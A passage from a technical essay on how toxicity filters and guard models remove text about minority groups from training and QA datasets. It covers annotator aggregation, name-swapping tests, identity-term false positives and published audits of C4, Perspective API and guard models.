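Once several people have judged each question, the builder has to turn their answers into one toxic share. The usual method is majority vote, which prevents one careless annotator from deciding a label alone but tends to override small groups. About 13.4% of Americans were African American when Goyal and colleagues recruited their raters. A random panel of five Americans would include at least one African American about half the time but a majority of them only 2% of the time, so an insult that only African Americans recognised would nearly always count as harmless.

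Under an any-annotator rule, a question counts as toxic if a single annotator marks it as toxic. This protects the minority view, but it also means that one annotator's mistake can make a harmless question count as toxic. If each annotator independently marks 10% of harmless questions as toxic, two annotators will mark 19% of them and five will mark 41%. With five annotators, a band with no toxic questions would therefore fail a 30% threshold. In the survey of 17,280 people, taking the highest of five ratings often let one outlier determine the result, so the researchers used the median instead. The any-annotator rule might suit rare and serious harms such as threats, if another person checks each question that only one annotator marked.

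A builder can calculate a separate toxic share for each group instead of merging them. If the shares are 22%, 25% and 41%, the builder can report all three so that readers can see whose judgment the threshold follows. The workload is manageable for a dataset like StreamingQA. If one annotator from each of three groups judged each of the 1,800 questions in the 36 bands, there would be 5,400 judgments, close to the roughly 5,500 examples that Liška and colleagues annotated.

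Even with separate shares, the builder still has to decide which group to follow. Following the strictest group deletes more ordinary text, perhaps including text by or about another minority, and averaging the shares brings back the problem with majority vote. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, calls the decision to model disagreement value-laden rather than merely technical. It makes sense to decide how to use the shares before anyone sees them, for the same reason that the bar should be fixed in advance.

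#### Asking the group a text is about

Members of a group are more likely to recognise a coded insult or a reclaimed slur, and they have the most to lose from a wrong decision. It seems reasonable to give their judgments extra weight for identity attacks. There is less reason to do so for profanity, where the specialised pools and the control pool differed widely on fewer than 1% of comments.

The main objection is that no pool can represent a whole group. The LGBTQ pool consisted of Americans aged 18 to 35, and a young gay man in that pool may not notice an insult to older transgender women. In the survey of 17,280 people, fitting Perspective API's threshold to each individual improved accuracy by 86% on average, while fitting it to each demographic group improved it by only 22%. Most of the variation was evidently between individuals. A builder can therefore describe the result only as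 the judgment of the annotators who took part, such as twelve Muslims in Britain, and not as the view of Muslims in general.

Many questions also concern more than one group. Either side could see a question about a clash between Hindus and Muslims as an identity attack, so a builder who asked only one side would be counting only that side's objections.

Reading abuse about oneself is also distressing, and the band procedure is hard on annotators because it begins with the highest scores. In the invented example, 41 of the first 50 questions were toxic. Goyal and colleagues limited comments with a Perspective API score above 0.6 to 30% of the total and gave raters a chatroom for support. Lee and colleagues offered access to online therapy and paid above £9 an hour. The American survey warned people about the content before they agreed to take part.

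A builder can reduce the distress and the cost by having a general pool of annotators read the top bands, where most people agree, and asking group members to judge only the bands near the threshold. Group members would then read fewer of the worst texts, and their answers would be more likely to affect the outcome. The builder should still show group members a few harmless-looking texts from the top bands, in case the general pool has mistaken ordinary speech for abuse.

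#### Expert panels

Experts can help most with definitions and disputed cases. A panel can discuss 30 difficult questions in an afternoon and turn its conclusions into examples for the annotators. Liška and colleagues consulted expert panels on their filtering approach, but they don't say what the experts recommended or whether the experts labelled any questions.

Having experts do all the annotation costs much more and doesn't remove bias. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier research in which amateurs were more likely than feminist and anti-racist activists to mislabel posts as racist or sexist. But a classifier trained on expert labels, which they also cite, flagged tweets resembling Black Americans' writing as sexist at nearly twice the rate of tweets resembling white Americans' writing. Experts who review disputed questions should therefore record their reasons, so that people from the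 groups concerned can challenge them.

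## Testing for false positives on identity terms and names

Even if annotators judge every sampled text correctly, the threshold they set can remove too much text about a minority. It applies to a whole score band, and some harmless texts may be in that band only because the classifier reacts to the minority's name. To measure this, a builder can replace the name with another and score the text again, and can separately count the texts in the band that mention a group.

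### Why a group's name raises the score

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced the problem to the training data for Jigsaw's classifier, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In a test set from the same source, 9.6% of the comments were toxic. If that held for the training data too, about 3% × 9.6% / 0.5%, or 58%, of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic. The last column below repeats this calculation for other terms. The results are rough because the published percentages are rounded.

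| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Toxic share among comments with the term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

A rule that called every comment containing "gay" toxic would have been right more than half the time on those pages, but it fails on other kinds of text. Jigsaw's slides on the problem give a toxicity score of 0.82 for "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" and 0.46 for a plain definition of the word "Muslim".

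A classifier could learn to use the surrounding words instead if it had enough harmless examples of the term, but those were scarce. More advanced models can have the same weakness. *SS-BERT* (2021) describes research in which a classifier built on BERT, an early language model, gave identity terms too much weight and neglected their context.

Some of the extra flags are correct, though. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) used Perspective API to score passages written by a language model. "Gay" appeared in 4.1% of the passages that scored above 0.5, compared with 0.7% of all passages. One of the researchers inspected 50 passages and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. This is one person's reading of a small sample, but it suggests that not every difference in flag rates is an error.

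### What retraining changed

Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, chosen to balance the most skewed terms. They then measured how far the false positive rate for each term was from the overall rate. The sum of these gaps fell by 29%. Adding the same number of random passages didn't reduce the sum. The classifier's general accuracy hardly changed in either case.

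*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) compares the first version of Perspective API's toxicity classifier with the sixth, which Jigsaw had trained with this method. They used simple made-up sentences, half of them toxic. The table gives the chance that a harmless sentence containing the identity term scored lower than a toxic sentence without it. A perfect classifier would reach 100%, and random scores would give 50%.

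| Term | First version | Sixth version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| homosexual | 43% | 91% |
| gay | 57% | 84% |
| lesbian | 67% | 98% |
| transgender | 93% | 99% |

This is a large improvement, but another of their measures barely changed. A harmless sentence containing "gay" scored higher than a harmless sentence without it about 98% of the time in the first version and about 97% of the time in the sixth. By the sixth version, these sentences scored lower than most toxic sentences but still higher than other harmless ones. Filtering at a high threshold would therefore keep many of them, but a low threshold could still remove them.

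Borkan and colleagues also tested both versions on real comments from online forums. The gains were mostly in comments shorter than 100 characters, where the original bias had been strongest and where Jigsaw had added the most harmless examples. These measures did not improve for comments about Black and Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no examples. Many of StreamingQA's questions are shorter than 100 characters, so the retraining probably helped with them, but not equally for every group.

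### Newer moderation tools

Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, tested moderation services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI by swapping majority terms for minority ones in otherwise identical sentences. Most minority terms raised the score, usually by a small amount. The effect was strongest for LGBTQ+ terms, which raised scores at all four services. It was generally larger in harmless sentences than in toxic ones, where a score that is already 0.95 has little room to rise.

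*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), a larger audit, added Perspective API and ran about five million queries. It found that the services still often relied on identity terms to predict hate speech, flagging too much content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people while missing implied attacks, especially on LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others. The audit also cites earlier tests in which Perspective API sometimes flagged particular groups too often but showed no systematic bias against any of them. Those tests did not cover dialects or implied hate.

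There is less evidence about guard models. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four guard models and six general-purpose language models on the same roughly 1,400 texts, half of them harmful. Two of the general-purpose models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, flagged a harmless sentence about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents. But Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of all the harmless texts, so its mistake on this sentence may be unrelated to sexuality.

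All four guard models raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, which averaged 33%. However, Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of harmful text and ShieldGemma missed 50%. Hu doesn't break the errors down by group, and all the models are small and a few generations old. A builder who wants to use a guard model will have to test it for identity bias.

### What set off StreamingQA's filter

Liška and colleagues list the false triggers they noticed but don't say how common each was or what caused it. The triggers seem to have four different causes.

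| Likely cause | Triggers | What a builder can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The word looks or sounds like an insult | Niger, some surnames | Replace the name and score the question again |
| The word has a harmless second meaning | "balls" in sport, "shoot" for a goal or a film | Read the question |
| The word reports violence without endorsing it | "death", "abuse", "shoot" with a gun | Judge whether the detail is needless |
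| The word is common in abuse of whole groups | "people" | Compare questions that mention groups with the rest |

The last row is the most speculative. The unexpected word "people" may be on the list because abusive comments often put it between a group's name and an insult, and a classifier could learn that pattern.

False positives on "balls" are spread over many teams and players, so no single subject loses much. But nearly every question about Niger contains the country's name, so a filter that reacts to it could remove much of the dataset's content on the country. Surnames may be similar, since one that sounds like an insult in English may be ordinary in another language. These deletions probably affect people with foreign names more.

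### The name-swapping test

A name should rarely affect whether a sentence is toxic. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) report in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* that the toxicity classifier they tested gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" a score of 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" a score of 0.69.

The researchers drew 1,000 comments from each of four collections: Facebook comments on politicians' posts, Facebook comments on other public figures' posts, Reddit comments, and posts from Fitocracy, a fitness forum. Each comment was at most 50 words long and contained "he", "she" or a related pronoun. They replaced the pronoun with one name after another and scored every version. Starting from pronouns avoided selection bias, since comments that already named somebody would have reflected that person's culture. The comments did not need labels because the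 test only compares a classifier's scores with each other.

| Measure | Definition | Result for toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score sensitivity | Average change in score when one particular name replaces the pronoun | About −0.02 to over +0.03 on Reddit, depending on the name |
| Score deviation | Standard deviation of a comment's scores across all the names, averaged over comments | 0.022 to 0.025 |
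| Score range | A comment's highest score minus its lowest, averaged over comments | 0.103 to 0.118 |
| Label distance | Disagreement between the comments flagged with the pronoun and those flagged with a name, averaged over names | 0.10 to 0.40, depending on the threshold |

StreamingQA's score bands are 0.05 wide, so an average range of 0.10 to 0.12 spans two of them. A question could score 0.73 with one name and 0.84 with another, and only the first version would stay in the dataset under the identity attack threshold of 0.75. The range depends only on the two most extreme names, so a longer list would tend to widen it. The standard deviation is less than half a band, so swapping one typical name for another would usually change a text's score by less than a full band.

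Prabhakaran and colleagues interpret the label distance as meaning that 10% to 40% of the comments labelled toxic could change label. The exact definition gives a somewhat milder result. If *A* is the set of comments flagged with the pronoun and *B* the set flagged with the name, the distance is

1 − |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

Suppose each set holds 100 comments and 75 are in both. Together they contain 125 different comments, so the distance is 1 − 75/125 = 0.40. A quarter of the originally flagged comments have dropped out, and 25 others have replaced them. By the same calculation, a distance of 0.10 means that about 5% drop out, which is still a lot for a change that should make no difference.

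The names came from a list of controversial people, based on how often users edited their Wikipedia pages. Results from these names probably overstate the effect for private individuals. But news questions are often about controversial people, so the list suits StreamingQA better than it would suit a collection of personal letters. Politicians and actors raised the scores more than musicians and athletes did, so a filter with this bias would be more likely to remove a question about a politician than the same question about a footballer.

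Sometimes the name does matter. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that comparing a man to Hitler is very different from comparing him to Gandhi. A few such cases have little effect on an average over thousands of comments, but a builder who uses name swaps to decide about a single text can't ignore them.

#### Names from different countries

Names can also suggest nationality. Barriere and Cifuentes (2024), in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, took 8,891 random English tweets and replaced the personal names in them with common names from different countries, making 50 versions of each tweet per country. They then ran the altered tweets through widely used classifiers for hate speech, offensive language, emotion and sentiment.

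| Names from | Change in tweets labelled hateful | Labelled offensive | Labelled angry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | +23.5% | +4.8% | +2.7% |
| United States | +22.0% | +6.1% | +4.0% |
| India | +10.0% | −1.6% | +8.7% |
| Spain | +6.0% | +2.7% | −0.4% |
| Morocco | +2.0% | −4.9% | +60.3% |

British and American names raised the number of hate labels the most. Moroccan names hardly affected hate labels but raised the number of anger labels by 60%. A dataset builder therefore can't assume that foreign names always get higher scores, or that a result for one label applies to another.

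The large percentage changes in hate labels may reflect only a small number of tweets. A 23.5% increase in hate labels came with a decrease of only 0.2% in the other label, which implies that roughly 1% of the original tweets were labelled hateful. Names from every listed country raised the hate count to some degree, perhaps because a random new name often fits a tweet badly, so comparing countries with each other is safer than comparing them with the original tweets.

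### Testing one's own filter

A builder can run both kinds of swap on harmless texts from the dataset. The identity terms in each pair should be equally neutral, such as "Christian" and "Muslim", and the sentence has to make sense with either. "Which Christian charity opened a food bank in Leeds?" works with both, but a question about a mosque would need the building changed too. Hartmann and colleagues built 34 neutral pairs for their 2024 audit, with several forms for each group ("female", "woman", "women"), because a classifier may react to one form and not another.

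Suppose a builder scores 400 harmless questions in two versions, one with the word "Christian" and one with "Muslim". The filter flags 8 of the "Christian" versions (2%) and 28 of the "Muslim" versions (7%). It flags 6 questions in both versions, which leaves 2 flagged only with "Christian" and 22 only with "Muslim". If the choice of word made no difference, each of these 24 questions would be equally likely to be flagged with either word, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in 25,000 tries. Because the two versions are otherwise identical, a few hundred questions are enough to detect a difference of this size. A clean result needs more caution, because a filter that flags none of 100 harmless texts about a group could still have a true flag rate as high as 3%.

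Most harmless texts score so low that no swap will get them flagged. The test should therefore include many harmless texts that score within about 0.10 of the threshold, where a small change in score can determine whether a text is flagged.

When a name swap changes the name of someone mentioned twice in a text, both mentions should get the same new name, as in *What is in a name?* (2025). *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), which tested language models on hospital triage, also swapped names within the same group, for example one Black woman's name for another's. These swaps show how much scores vary between names within a group. A builder should attribute a difference between groups to ethnicity only if it is larger than that variation.

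Names and identity terms need separate tests, because a filter could pass a test that uses names and still fail one that uses identity terms. *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025) measured stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions, and GPT-4o's bias score fell from 0.035 to 0.006 when names replaced explicit nationalities.

A language model used as a filter may also rate the same text differently from one run to the next. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) measured this by running identical prompts twice. Gemma3 changed its severity rating in 8.3% of these repeats and in 10.5% of the cases where the patient's stated identity changed, so most of the apparent identity effect was noise. Ministral-3 changed its rating in 35% of the repeats. A builder should run the unchanged texts twice before attributing any changes in rating to the change in identity.

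### Splitting each band by group mention

Swapping identity terms and names shows what a classifier reacts to, but not how much harmless text the filter will delete. The builder has to look at the score bands to find that out. Suppose a band holds 200 texts, 50 of which mention a minority.

| Part of the band | Texts | Toxic | Harmless | Toxic share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No group mentioned | 150 | 60 | 90 | 40% |
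| Group mentioned | 50 | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| Whole band | 200 | 65 | 135 | 32.5% |

With a bar of 30%, the filter deletes the whole band because the pooled share of toxic texts is 32.5%. Among the texts that mention the group, it deletes 45 harmless ones to remove 5 toxic ones. That makes sense only if keeping a toxic text is at least nine times as bad as losing a harmless one, but a 30% bar implies a ratio of 2.3. If the two parts were judged separately, the filter would delete the 150 other texts and keep the 50 that mention the group.

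Pooling can also hide abuse. If the 150 texts were 10% toxic and the 50 about the group were 60% toxic, the pooled share would be 22.5%, and the whole band could stay in the dataset, including 30 toxic texts about the group.

The usual sample of 50 texts is too small to split by whether they mention the group. In a random sample from the first band, only about 12 would mention it. If one of those 12 were toxic, the true toxic share among all 50 texts in the band that mention the group could still be as high as 34%, which is over the bar. The builder should sample separately from the texts that mention the group and those that don't, or read all 50 that do.

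A word list is an unreliable way to find texts that mention an identity group. It will match "black" as the colour of a car and miss "same-sex marriage", which Borkan and colleagues give as an example of a mention without a listed term. They had people mark the identities mentioned in about 450,000 comments. For a few hundred texts near a threshold, annotators can note any group mentioned while they judge toxicity, which takes little extra time.

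The identity attack category needs a different split, by group, because almost every real identity attack mentions one. If 50% of the texts about one religion in a score band are toxic, but only 10% of those about another are, the classifier is probably reacting too strongly to the second religion's name.

### Choosing a remedy

#### Separate thresholds

A builder can run the band procedure twice, once for texts that mention a group and once for the rest, and get a threshold for each. Both runs use the same 30% bar, but texts reach it at different scores.

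A higher threshold for texts that mention a group works if the classifier scores those texts too high but still ranks the toxic ones above the harmless ones. In Borkan and colleagues' made-up sentences, the first version of Perspective API ranked a toxic sentence containing "gay" above a harmless one with the same word 98% of the time. A higher threshold for those sentences would have removed most of the false positives without missing many toxic ones. The benefit would be smaller for real comments, which are harder to rank.

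The main objection is that a looser threshold keeps more real attacks on the people the remedy is meant to protect. If the 5 toxic texts kept in the example are vicious enough, keeping them could be worse than losing 45 harmless texts, and the builder should then use a lower threshold for attacks on that group. But the builder doesn't have to decide in advance that the threshold will be looser. In Borkan and colleagues' forum comments, 28% of comments mentioning homosexuality were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. With data like that, the procedure might well produce a stricter threshold for texts about gay people.

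Moderators of a live forum have another reason to be wary of a looser threshold for text that names a group, since users could add a group's name to an insult to qualify for it. This hardly matters for articles that journalists have already published.

Separate thresholds also require a lot of text. StreamingQA's filter removed only about 840 questions across six categories, and dividing those by score band and group would leave many subsets with only a few questions.

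#### Reading the texts that mention a group

Because so few questions are flagged, annotators can read every one that mentions a group. In the example, they would read all 50 texts, remove the 5 toxic ones and keep the 45 harmless ones, provided they judge correctly. This would also largely answer the objection about real attacks, and it would take five minutes at the pace of Wei and colleagues' annotator.

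Builders of much larger collections may want people to review only the cases where the classifier is unsure. Hu tested this with people reviewing the least confident half of the decisions. The error rate in the other half was 8% for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 17% over all its decisions. For OLMo-2-7B, the error rate in the other half was still 25%.

A classifier that has learned to treat a group's name as abuse may make mistakes with high confidence. In Hu's test, Llama-3.1-8B was highly confident about many of the harmless texts it flagged. Reviewing only uncertain cases would miss errors like these, so the builder should also review a random sample of high-scoring texts that mention each group.

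#### Averaging over swapped names

Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest scoring several versions of a text with different names and averaging the scores. Suppose a question scores 0.86 for insult with its original surname, which sounds like an insult. With five other surnames it scores 0.74, 0.76, 0.78, 0.79 and 0.83, which average 0.78. StreamingQA's insult threshold is 0.80, so using the average would keep a question that would otherwise be deleted. The names are swapped only for scoring, and the dataset keeps the original question.

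Averaging suits surnames and could also help with Niger, if the builder swaps in other countries. It suits terms such as "Muslim" or "gay" less well, because replacing the group in an attack can turn a familiar slander into nonsense, and the average would then understate how hostile the original was. Averaging can also hide an insult that depends on the name, like the comparison with Hitler. A person should read any text whose original score is far above its average.

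The average is a new score with its own distribution, so the builder has to calculate it before dividing the scores into bands. The extra scoring can be slow. *Lost in Moderation* reports that Perspective API allowed one query a second. At that rate, scoring all of StreamingQA's questions with 20 names each would take about 34 days. A builder who already has a threshold in mind can save most of this time by calculating the average only for texts whose original score is within about 0.10 of it.

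## Measuring which groups a filter removes

Researchers have counted how many mentions of each group a finished filter removes from large collections of web pages, as a measure of how much text about that group it deletes. The results differ a lot between filters and also depend on what the researchers counted.

### The C4 blocklist

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web pages that developers used to train early large language models such as T5. Its makers took an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and deleted every page containing any word on a blocklist of "bad" words.

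*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist had removed 30 million of 395 million pages (7.6%), but 21% of the text. The average page it removed was about three times as long as the average page it kept, presumably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word.

The blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in white American English and 7.2% in other English. The researchers estimated each page's dialect with a statistical model built from tweets. People swear more freely in tweets than on most web pages, so the model may have assigned some pages to a minority dialect partly because of their swear words. That would exaggerate the gap, but the effect would have to be strong to explain the difference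 between 42% and 6.2%.

For identity terms, Dodge and colleagues published a measure of association instead of removal rates. They searched for 22 patterns, such as "lesbian" and "muslim", and calculated the pointwise mutual information between each term and deletion:

PMI = log [ P(deleted, given that the page has the term) / P(deleted) ].

A pointwise mutual information (PMI) of 0 between a term and removal means that the filter removes pages containing the term at the average rate of 7.6%. If the logarithm is natural, a PMI of 1 means 2.7 times that rate, or about 21%. "Lesbian" and "gay" were among the terms most strongly associated with removal. The comparison with majority groups is less reliable, because the pattern for "straight" also matches "a straight road" and the one for "white" matches "white wine".

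The team also read samples of the removed pages, and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive. So the blocklist removed a good deal of harmless text about gay people, but most of the removed pages containing those words were sexual or offensive. The team then sorted 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 31% of the pages were in largely sexual clusters, and other clusters covered medicine, religion, gaming and infant care.

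### Seven filters on the same web pages

Blocklists are crude, and developers have since tried other methods. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and found eight approaches, including toxicity classifiers, lists of banned websites and unspecified internal safety policies. They list ten models, including Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, under "not mentioned". That list isn't entirely reliable. It also includes GPT-4, but according to *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open training corpus, OpenAI reported using word lists and its own classifiers to remove documents that broke its usage policies.

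Developers who name their filter often still omit details that outsiders would need to test it. Google said it used Perspective API to identify toxic text for PaLM 2, but *Dolma* notes that the company gave neither the threshold nor the unit of text it scored. Stranisci and Hardmeier single out *Dolma* as an exception because its developers tested their toxicity classifier on several varieties of English. Others have reused *Dolma*'s classifiers, for example to build *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of openly licensed text.

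Stranisci and Hardmeier compared seven filters by running them on five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, each with about 103,000 documents. They found people's names in the text and looked them up in Wikidata, a public database, to get each person's gender and origin. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

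| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women | Women's share of the mentions left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (mentions per sample) | 85,276 | 15,272 | 22,185 | 5,292 | 21.5% |
| C4 blocklist | −2.3% | −1.6% | −4.2% | −3.0% | 21.2% |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | −0.4% | −0.6% | −0.5% | −0.9% | 21.4% |
| Perspective API at 0.8 | −0.11% | −0.11% | −0.13% | −0.11% | 21.5% |
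| FastText, *Dolma*'s classifier | −0.3% | −0.3% | −0.9% | −0.7% | 21.4% |
| profanity-check at 0.8 | −0.21% | −0.22% | −0.89% | −0.52% | 21.4% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | −15.1% | −17.2% | −12.7% | −11.2% | 22.1% |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | −44.6% | −42.6% | −33.1% | −33.4% | 24.7% |

The blocklist, FastText and profanity-check all removed mentions of women at a clearly higher rate than mentions of men. But they removed mentions of post-colonial women at a lower rate than mentions of Western women, and the blocklist also removed mentions of post-colonial men at a lower rate than mentions of Western men. Only Hatebase consistently removed mentions of post-colonial people at a higher rate. The conclusion that filters make vulnerable groups less visible therefore holds here for women, but mostly not for people of post-colonial origin.

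The last two filters target quality rather than harm, keeping pages that resemble Wikipedia, or pages that Reddit users have linked to and upvoted. They changed women's share much more than any toxicity filter did, and in the opposite direction, while leaving in most of the sentences that the other filters had flagged. A builder worried about the balance between men and women should check the quality filter as well as the toxicity filter.

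The lexicons' most frequent matches help explain some of these losses. The blocklist's top five include "dick", so the filter has probably removed some sentences about men named Dick. Hatebase's top five include "slave" and "married to", so it can remove a history of slavery or an ordinary biography. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed. Part of the gender gap therefore comes from text about pornography, which some dataset builders would remove on purpose.

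#### What Perspective API's equal rates mean

Perspective API left each group's share of the mentions almost unchanged, so not every toxicity filter reduces the representation of women or post-colonial people, though this is a narrow counterexample.

One reason is that the filter removed very little. It flagged 459 sentences, compared with 2,155 for profanity-check and 2,649 for FastText. At a threshold of 0.5 it would have removed more, and the rates could have differed more. The rates are also based on few deletions. Over all five samples, 0.11% of the mentions of post-colonial women is about 29 mentions. The 95% interval for that rate is about 0.08% to 0.16%, so the true rate could be about 40% higher than the rate for Western men.

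The study also counted only people famous enough to be in Wikidata. A sentence about a Muslim politician may never use the word "Muslim", and the classifier's score rises mostly because of such words. So the rates can be equal for named people but unequal for text about Muslims or gay people in general.

The toxicity filters in this test removed single sentences. The C4 pipeline deleted the whole page, which is why the same blocklist removed 7.6% of pages in 2019 but only 1.6% to 4.2% of mentions here. A builder who deletes a document for one flagged sentence will lose much more than the table shows.

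### Filters and guard models in 2026

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) returned to the August 2024 crawl to test four filters and three guard models. They searched for identity words as well as named people, which let them include transgender people. The filters were the blocklist, Hatebase, FastText and HateBERT, a language model retrained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The table gives the percentage of sentences each system flagged.

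| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Western Europe | Central America |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4 blocklist | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 99.3 |
| Hatebase | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 15.1 | 0.2 |
| FastText | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 29.0 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 6.5 | 95.9 |
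| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 26.9 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 37.9 | 98.7 |

The blocklist and the three guard models flagged transgender mentions 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones, and mentions of women 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as mentions of men. But Hatebase and FastText flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, and HateBERT flagged almost nothing. Stranisci and colleagues' table therefore doesn't support their conclusion that all the systems over-flag marginalised groups.

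#### Rates among flagged sentences

The researchers calculated these percentages on 72,659 sentences that, by their description, at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so the percentages are not removal rates. The 76.8% figure, for example, doesn't mean that the blocklist deletes three-quarters of all sentences about transgender people.

Restricting the sample like this can reverse a comparison. Suppose the dataset has 10,000 sentences about each of two groups. For group A, the blocklist flags 100 sentences and the other filters flag another 100, so the blocklist accounts for 50% of the flagged sentences. For group B, the blocklist flags 80 and the other filters flag another 20, so it accounts for 80%. The blocklist appears to affect group B more, although it flags fewer sentences about that group.

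The restriction seems to matter in practice. In the earlier test, FastText removed mentions of women at more than twice the rate for men. In the 2026 audit, its rates were nearly equal, at 25.5% for women and 23.5% for men. The two studies counted mentions differently, but one likely reason for the smaller gap is that the blocklist also flags women more often, which increases the total that FastText's flags are divided by.

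The published figures also don't quite fit the description of the sample. If each sentence was flagged by at least one of the four filters, the four rates for any group must add up to at least 100%. For men they add up to 77%, so at least 23% of the sentences about men were not flagged by any filter. Perhaps the researchers selected the sentences with other settings. For transgender mentions the rates add up to 101%, so the two groups may contain quite different proportions of unflagged sentences, which alone could produce part of the gap.

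The guard models did not select the sample, so their rates are a little easier to interpret. But Qwen3Guard's rate rises along with the blocklist's, from 42% and 47% respectively for men to 57% and 61% for women and 68% and 77% for transgender people. Both rates may be higher for women and transgender people because these sentences about them happen to contain more sexual content. Testing whether the identity itself affects the rates would require comparing sentences of the same kind across groups, or swapping the identity terms.

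#### Central America

The near-total flagging of Central American mentions is the most striking result in the audit. Stranisci and colleagues don't say how many sentences are behind it, only that the regional analysis had 9,975 in total and at least 50 for each region they analysed. The rounded percentages give a lower limit, however. The smallest number of sentences that could produce all seven figures is 458. (The same arithmetic gives as few as 63 for Eastern Europe.)

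Llama Guard's rate is based on 458 sentences. If these were independent, its 95% interval would be about 94% to 97%. But a single spam page can repeat the same phrase dozens of times. If the sentences came from only 20 pages, and every sentence on a page got the same verdict, the interval would widen to roughly 76% to 99%. The researchers accounted for repetition within documents when they measured agreement between systems, but not when they calculated these intervals.

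The content of the sentences matters more than their number. The blocklist, which is mainly sexual vocabulary, matched 99.3% of them, while the list of slurs matched 0.2%. They look like pornographic advertising that uses nationalities as search terms. If so, the systems may have been right about most of them. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't include any of the sentences. Reading 50 of them, from as many different pages as possible, would probably show whether it is correct.

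The regional results don't show a simple divide between the West and other regions, either. Llama Guard's flag rate for Western Asia, which includes much of the Middle East, was 7.5%, about as low as for Western Europe. Its rates for North America and the Caribbean were also close, at 30.3% and 31.7%.

#### The annotators who would keep 88.5%

Two linguistics students interning with the research team read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those that a guard model had flagged. The sample can't show whether about nine in ten deletions are mistakes.

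The researchers deliberately chose more sentences on which the filters and guard models disagreed. This is a good way to study disagreement, but it probably leaves out many of the clearest cases of abuse. As an invented example, suppose 60% of all flagged sentences are clear cases, of which annotators would keep half, and 40% are disputed cases, of which they would keep 95%. They would keep 68% of all flagged sentences, but 90.5% of a sample in which 90% of the cases are disputed. The researchers could correct for this with real figures by weighting each type of sentence by how common it is.

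The two annotators also disagreed on 15% of the 500 sentences, and their kappa was 0.46. If they were about equally strict, each would have removed about 83 sentences, with about 46 removed by both. Requiring both votes for removal would keep about 91% of the sentences, and letting either annotator remove a sentence would keep about 76%. Stranisci and colleagues describe the annotation as a first pass and accept that two people can't represent how judgments vary between cultures.

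### Running the same audit

Dataset builders can audit a filter better than outsiders can because they have the deleted text. Liška and colleagues released only the StreamingQA questions that remained after filtering, so nobody else can calculate flag rates by group. Builders who can't publish the deleted text can still publish how many items the filter flagged in each group.

The first step, before any filtering, is to find every text that mentions each group, flagged or not. A word list is a reasonable start, but someone has to check its matches. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), a collection of online discussion about social groups, refined its searches until fewer than 10% of the matches in random samples were irrelevant. This took one round with a neural network and a set of text patterns for sexuality, age and body weight, and more rounds for other groups.

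Keyword matches that aren't about a group hide differences in removal rates between groups. Suppose a filter removes 2.5% of texts about Black people and 0.5% of texts that use "black" for a colour. If 40% of the texts matching "black" are about colours, the measured removal rate for texts about Black people is only 1.7%.

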